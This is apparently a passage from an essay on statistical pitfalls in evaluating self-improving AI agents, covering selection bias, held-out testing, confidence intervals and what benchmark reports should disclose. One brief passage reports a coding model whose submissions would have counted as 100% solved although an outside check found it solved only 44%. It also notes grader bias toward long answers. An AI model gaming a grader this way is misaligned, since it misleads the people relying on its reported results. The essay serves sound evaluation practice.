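The main limit of Hu and Tang's experiments is that their tasks were classification and arithmetic, with no tools or long sequences of actions. Agents add random variation between runs of the same task. If that variation is independent for each candidate, it increases *e* in the formula, and the winner's curse should be larger for the same number of tasks and spread of true effects. But a change to an agent's tools could have larger effects than a new instruction, which would make good candidates easier to recognise.

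Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, applied GEPA to a real agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The agent's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on 24 validation tasks and from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 held-out tasks about different topics. The held-out gain was only about 40% as large as the validation gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on Polyglot shrank less, by about a third.

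Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small set with a noisy grader, rather than to memorisation. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers to training questions, but these answers did not increase the reward even on the questions they came from. Selection could plausibly explain the actual overstatement of 0.12. The paper's margin of error on 500 tasks implies a standard error of about 0.065 for a gain measured on 24, so choosing the best of GEPA's six new prompts could inflate the measured gain by as much as about 0.08 on average.

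Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found no average gain when a program rewrote an agent's scaffold. They divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for developing new scaffolds, 10 for choosing among them and 34 for the final test. The average test score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the rewriting, with changes of +1.2, 0 and −1.4 points for the individual models.

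They conclude that the search overfitted its training tasks. However, in a separate experiment where the program was scored on the same 89 tasks it searched on, the average first-attempt score rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain that could fail to carry over to new tasks. A test on 34 tasks could also miss a modest gain. If two scaffolds get different results on a fifth of the tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 15 points with one run of each. Averaging over two runs and three models narrows the margin, but not enough to rule out an improvement of a few points.

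Their comparison of budgets is more informative for a developer. When the model had no access to the tests that grade the tasks, the original scaffold scored 68.2% with a single attempt per task and 72.3% when the model made five attempts and picked its own best answer. The rewritten scaffolds scored 67.4%.

Rewriting the scaffold worked much better on unfamiliar games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could revise the scaffold as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agent adapted to each game separately and was scored on the same games, so the results show that adapting helped, but not that one improved scaffold would work elsewhere.

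Repeating the final evaluation removes only part of the winner's curse. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* reports repeated evaluations of its selected coding agents on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks used in the search. These repeats will lower the score of an agent that won through lucky attempts, but not the score of one that won because those 60 tasks happen to suit it.

Some variation arises in the search itself. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two methods that let a web agent save notes after each task and use them on later ones. They ran each method three times on three benchmarks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between runs with the notes than without them. With ReasoningBank, one of the two methods, the gap between the best and worst runs on 180 GitLab tasks grew from 4.4 points to 7.8, because an early accident could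 lead to a bad note that affected everything after it.

The order of the tasks mattered too. With the default order, which begins with easier tasks, ReasoningBank improved the average score on the WebArena benchmark by 1.5 points, but three runs were too few to distinguish this gain from chance. With shuffled tasks, it lowered the score by 4.5 points. Neither method tests a note before saving it, so these agents have no selection set to enlarge. When a search does have a selection set, testing the winning agent on thousands of held-out tasks would measure that agent's performance precisely. Finding out whether the method usually produces an agent as good would still require repeating the search.

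## How to report results from few tasks

An evaluator might get a score of 62% by running one agent, chosen beforehand, on 50 random tasks, or by testing 20 versions and reporting the best one's score on the same tasks used to select it. The second score is probably too high, but readers can allow for that only if the report explains how the version was selected.

### What evaluators disclose

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes its tests and risks. Anthropic's cards report averages of several runs. According to Digital Applied (2026), the coding scores for Claude Fable 5 in the June 2026 card are averages of five trials, while the competing models' scores come from their developers' own cards. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safety refusal, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over partway through. The published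 score therefore describes a system of two models, although the table names only one.

An average is more useful when reported with its spread. The web page *swe bench* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 59.0% over five trials on coding tasks that include screenshots, with individual trials ranging from 56.4% to 61.4%. That range implies a standard deviation of about 2 points per trial and a standard error of about 1 point for the average. These estimates cover variation between runs but not variation from the choice of tasks.

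Readers can also mistake a standard error for a 95% margin, since both are written with "±". On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific investigations, Vellum reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 7 to 9 points. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 52.6% is clearly better than Fable 5's 24.7%, but Claude Opus 5's 29.0% might be higher than Fable 5's score only by luck.

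A report can also describe its methods incorrectly. Anthropic (2026) corrected the June card two weeks after release because the card described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark that the published runs had not yet included.

Leaderboards vary in what they disclose. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a test of agents in business software and named its scaffold, Stirrup, and each model's effort setting. In the announcement, Fable 5 leads Gemini 3.5 Flash by 51% to 50%. If two agents disagree on 20% of tasks, detecting a real one-point difference takes about 15,700 tasks with one run each, so a benchmark of ordinary size can't reliably show which of these two is better.

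The AA-3D leaderboard tests models on building 3D scenes, using 55 tasks, and gives 95% intervals for their Elo ratings, which summarise head-to-head comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2's interval (1,246 to 1,297) lies entirely above Claude Sonnet 5.5's (1,176 to 1,232), so the lead looks real. However, EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* points out that the leaderboard does not show when Fable was evaluated, which matters because providers sometimes change the model behind a name.

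A report can be honest even when it rests on very little evidence. The evaluation group METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It said this judgment rested mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. It also dated its observations and disclosed that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text.

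The papers that introduced the main agent benchmarks are weaker examples to follow. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark on fruit-fly research, notes that those for SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld all give scores without formal confidence intervals.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that used different scaffolds and gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon's reading, they still could not tell which score to cite. They then rated twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, against 0.66 for four papers on older question-and-answer and programming tests. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. The ratings are rough, since one person scored each paper once,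 and they cover the benchmarks' original papers rather than later evaluations. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also use the term "silent subsetting" for reporting a benchmark score after running only part of the benchmark, usually to save money.

Fuller reporting takes only a few sentences, as some newer papers show. *SciLENS* (2026), on agents that search scientific literature, reports means and standard deviations over five runs, explains where the randomness comes from, and corrects its paired tests for multiple comparisons across six benchmarks. *ACED-Bench* (2026) resamples its test worlds to get confidence intervals and uses McNemar's test for paired differences.

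### An audit of self-improvement papers

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Most of the studies had appeared since the start of September 2026.

| What the study reports | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 90% |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% |
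| Uncertainty for the main result | 51% |
| A comparison method with the same budget | 37% |
| At least two full searches, each with a separate evaluation | 22% |

Of the studies that account for the gap between 90% and 60%, 14 also selected on their evaluation tasks, 5 held out only part of the main result, and 8 did not explain how the tasks related to the search.

The 60% is probably too high. A language model did most of the coding, and where it disagreed with a human reader on a random sample, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. In the human-checked sample, 10 of 22 self-improvement studies (45%) evaluated on tasks not used for selection, though this figure is also uncertain (Wilson interval 27% to 65%). Arce's audit of 41 papers, which Hu and Tang cite, also suggests a lower figure. According to its title, most papers on self-improving agents fail two or more "evaluation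 traps".

Chen and colleagues also show why the number of accepted changes is poor evidence of progress. Suppose a search tries 99 changes, none of which helps or harms, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. If the measurement errors are independent, it will accept 4.2 changes on average, and the scores in its log will rise steadily.

### What a report should state

| The report should state | Error it guards against |
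|---|---|
| The claim: a score on these tasks, on the whole benchmark or on similar tasks, or a comparison of agents | Reading a narrow result as a broad one |
| The benchmark version, the number of tasks, how the evaluator drew them and what they left out | Taking a part for the whole, or an easy subset for a random one |
| Runs per task and how the evaluator combined them | Counting repeats as new tasks, or the best attempt as a typical one |
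| The model version and settings, the scaffold version, time and cost limits, and the date | Crediting the model with the scaffold's effect |
| The grader and its version | Mistaking a change in grading for a change in ability |
| Every gate, and when the evaluator fixed it | Moving a threshold after seeing the scores |
| How many candidates the developer tried and dropped | Taking the luckiest score for a typical one |
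| Which tasks provided feedback, gated candidates or decided the winner | Presenting selection results as a test |
| The interval method, what variation it covers and how often the evaluator looked | A margin that is too narrow for the claim |

Small differences in how a report words its definition of success can change a result a great deal. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) found that counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores on the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench by 17.7 to 20.4 points over single attempts. The choice of grader matters as much. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts labeled the results, but GPT-4o ranked first when a small language model did. Jarmak describes a coding model that would have scored 100% if every submission counted as a success,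 though an outside check found that it solved the task in only 44% of its trials.

The claim determines which of the other entries matter most. Showing only that a final agent is better than the starting one requires testing both on fresh tasks, while showing that the search method reliably produces better agents also requires repeating the search. Of the 26 studies in the audit that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 tested an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points with equal budgets.

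A dated plan is the simplest way to show when the evaluator set a gate. Hu and Tang list the deviations from the plan for their main study and disclose that they archived the analysis script ten minutes after the study started, when 16 of 336 runs had finished.

### A worked report

In this invented example, a developer draws 50 tasks at random from a benchmark of 500 and creates 20 new versions of an agent. Each version attempts the first 10 tasks once. Eight solve at least five and attempt the other 40. The best of them solves 31 of 50, and the starting agent solves 24. A misleading report would read:

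> Our improved agent solves 62% of the benchmark, up from 48%.

The agent attempted only a tenth of the benchmark, and nothing in the sentence suggests that 19 other versions existed. An accurate report is longer:

> We drew 50 of the benchmark's 500 tasks at random and ran 20 new versions of our agent once on each of the first 10. Eight versions solved at least five, the threshold we had set in advance, and went on to attempt the other 40. The best version solved 31 of the 50 (62%; 95% Wilson interval 48–74%, not adjusted for selection). The starting agent solved 24 of the same 50. All versions used the same model.

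The words "not adjusted for selection" matter because the interval is right for one agent chosen in advance, but not for the best of 20 versions. If every version had a 50% chance of solving each task, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one passed the gate and solved 31 or more tasks.

To check the gain, the developer runs both the starting agent and the winner on 64 of the 450 tasks that the search never touched. The starting agent solves 32 and the winner 36. The winner alone solves nine, and the starting agent alone solves five. The report can now add:

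> Of 64 further random tasks, the chosen version solved 36 and the starting agent solved 32, a gain of 6 percentage points (95% interval −5 to 18).

The apparent gain has fallen from 14 points to 6, and the interval includes zero. The new estimate is free of selection bias but still too uncertain to show that the search produced a better agent. The developer could reasonably deploy the winner anyway, since it is more likely to be better than worse, but could not reasonably advertise a 14-point improvement.

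### A difference between two agents

Suppose, in another invented case, that agents A and B each attempt the same 200 random tasks once. A solves 118 and B solves 108. "A outperforms B, 59% to 54%" is a misleading summary because it presents the order of two scores as the order of two agents. A better version gives the counts that a reader needs for a paired test:

> On the same 200 tasks, agent A solved 118 and agent B solved 108. A alone solved 26 and B alone solved 16. A's lead is 5 percentage points (95% interval −1 to 11), so this test does not show which agent is better.

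Two equally good agents would split their disagreements at least this unevenly 16% of the time. The evaluator would need about 650 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of 5 points.

Huang proposes that evaluators also state in advance how large a lead has to be to matter. By default, Huang requires a lead of at least 2 points and an interval that excludes zero. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified form 45 pairs, and if every code repository counts equally, only 5 pairs have a clear winner by this rule. In 39 pairs, the evidence is too imprecise or the lead is too small, and in one, the conclusion depends on how much weight each repository gets. When Huang widened the intervals to account for making all 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner. Two of the top submissions scored 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks in 500.

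A developer can use the ordinary interval if they compare only two agents and chose them before seeing any results, but they need the wider interval if they pick the most striking of 45 comparisons after seeing the results.

### Agents that a gate stopped

The 12 versions that failed the gate in the worked example also belong in the report. Their results should appear with the number of tasks they attempted, separately from the final scores. A few rows might look like this:

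| Agent | First 10 tasks | All 50 tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen version | 8 | 31 (62%) | 48–74% |
| Second-best version | 7 | 29 (58%) | 44–71% |
| Stopped version C | 4 | not attempted | 17–69% |
| Stopped version D | 2 | not attempted | 6–51% |

Version C's interval includes 62%, so the table is not good evidence that C is worse than the winner. If C had attempted all 50 tasks, it would have solved between 4 and 44. Counting the unattempted tasks as failures, as Hyperagents does, would lower C's score from 40% to 8%.

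Ranking C by its 40% would be unfair as well. Agents that fail a gate have, on average, been unlucky on its tasks. An agent with a true solve rate of 50% averages 34% on the tasks of a 5-of-10 gate when it fails and 60% when it passes. If a comparison between stopped agents and survivors is necessary, it should use only the tasks that both attempted and include a warning that those tasks favour the survivors.

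A report should also separate agents that did not run from agents that ran but scored too low. "Seven versions crashed and five solved fewer than five tasks" describes a search quite different from one in which all 12 worked.

A developer can estimate how many good agents the gate stopped by running a random sample of the stopped agents on the remaining tasks. Testing five of the 12 on the remaining 40 tasks takes 200 runs, which costs about $650 at HAL's median price for software issues. If none of the five matches the winner's score, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most four of the 12 would. This limit is loose, but the developer can't set one without the extra runs.

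### Ranks, unused tasks and public result files

Ndzomga recommends reporting ranks rather than raw scores when the evaluator has chosen the subset by difficulty. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks, of which earlier agents almost always solved 10, rarely solved 50, and had mixed results on the other 40. An agent that solves all of the easy tasks, 2 of the hard ones and 24 of the middle ones scores 36% on the benchmark but 60% on the middle tasks alone. The choice of tasks would affect its rank much less.

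Ranks hide the size of each lead, can change when a new agent joins, and don't show a buyer whether the best agent is good enough. They also turn ties into an order, so a ranking from few tasks should group agents whose results are too close to distinguish. A report can still give the score from a random subset, which is an unbiased estimate of the full score as long as the search did not use those tasks.

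Hu and Tang recommend that self-improvement studies publish a held-out score and its standard error next to the selection score. Their check on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but its typical error of about 6 points was as large as the average real gain. At the same noise level, detecting a gain of that size 80% of the time takes roughly 425 items.

Setting aside 64 tasks can be difficult when evaluating agents. The version of SWE-bench Verified that HAL uses has only 50 tasks, and setting aside 64 of Terminal-Bench's 89 would leave 25 for the search. The 128 runs would cost about $420 at $3.26 a task, but more than $6,000 at the $48 average for the long command-line tasks that Li and colleagues measured. The tasks also no longer count as unused once a developer rejects an agent based on its results on them and searches again.

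A correction that needs no further evaluation uses the search's own records to shrink each reported gain according to how noisy the candidates' scores were. In Hu and Tang's searches, this removed most of the overstatement on average. It still left errors between −8.5 and +5.8 points in individual settings, so it can complement a held-out check but not replace it.

Testing on unused tasks does not protect against a biased grader. If a search favors agents that write long answers because a language-model grader scores them higher, the same grader will score long answers higher on new tasks too. Chen and colleagues therefore ask for independent tasks and an independent grader, such as a program that checks the result directly.

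The most useful addition would be a public file with one row per agent, task and run, which records the result, the cost, the stage and whether the task influenced selection. The worked example would need 698 rows. A reader could use them to recalculate the intervals, compare any two versions task by task, or leave out the gate's tasks. Hardy and colleagues relied on such records for their reliability estimates, and Ndzomga relied on them for replays. DataAgentBench and Open Agent publish only coarser scores, so Huang could compare grouped results for these benchmarks but could not calculate uncertainty from individual tasks.

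Evaluators with private tasks have a good reason to hesitate before publishing results for each task, because developers could see which hidden tasks their agents fail. Replacing task names with codes helps only partly, since a developer who submits many versions can still learn from the pattern of passes and failures. These evaluators could release the per-task results after retiring the tasks, and until then publish, for each pair of agents, the number of tasks that one passed and the other failed. The case for withholding results is weak for public benchmarks, because a list of passes and failures, unlike full logs of an agent's work, contains no solutions that could leak into future training data.
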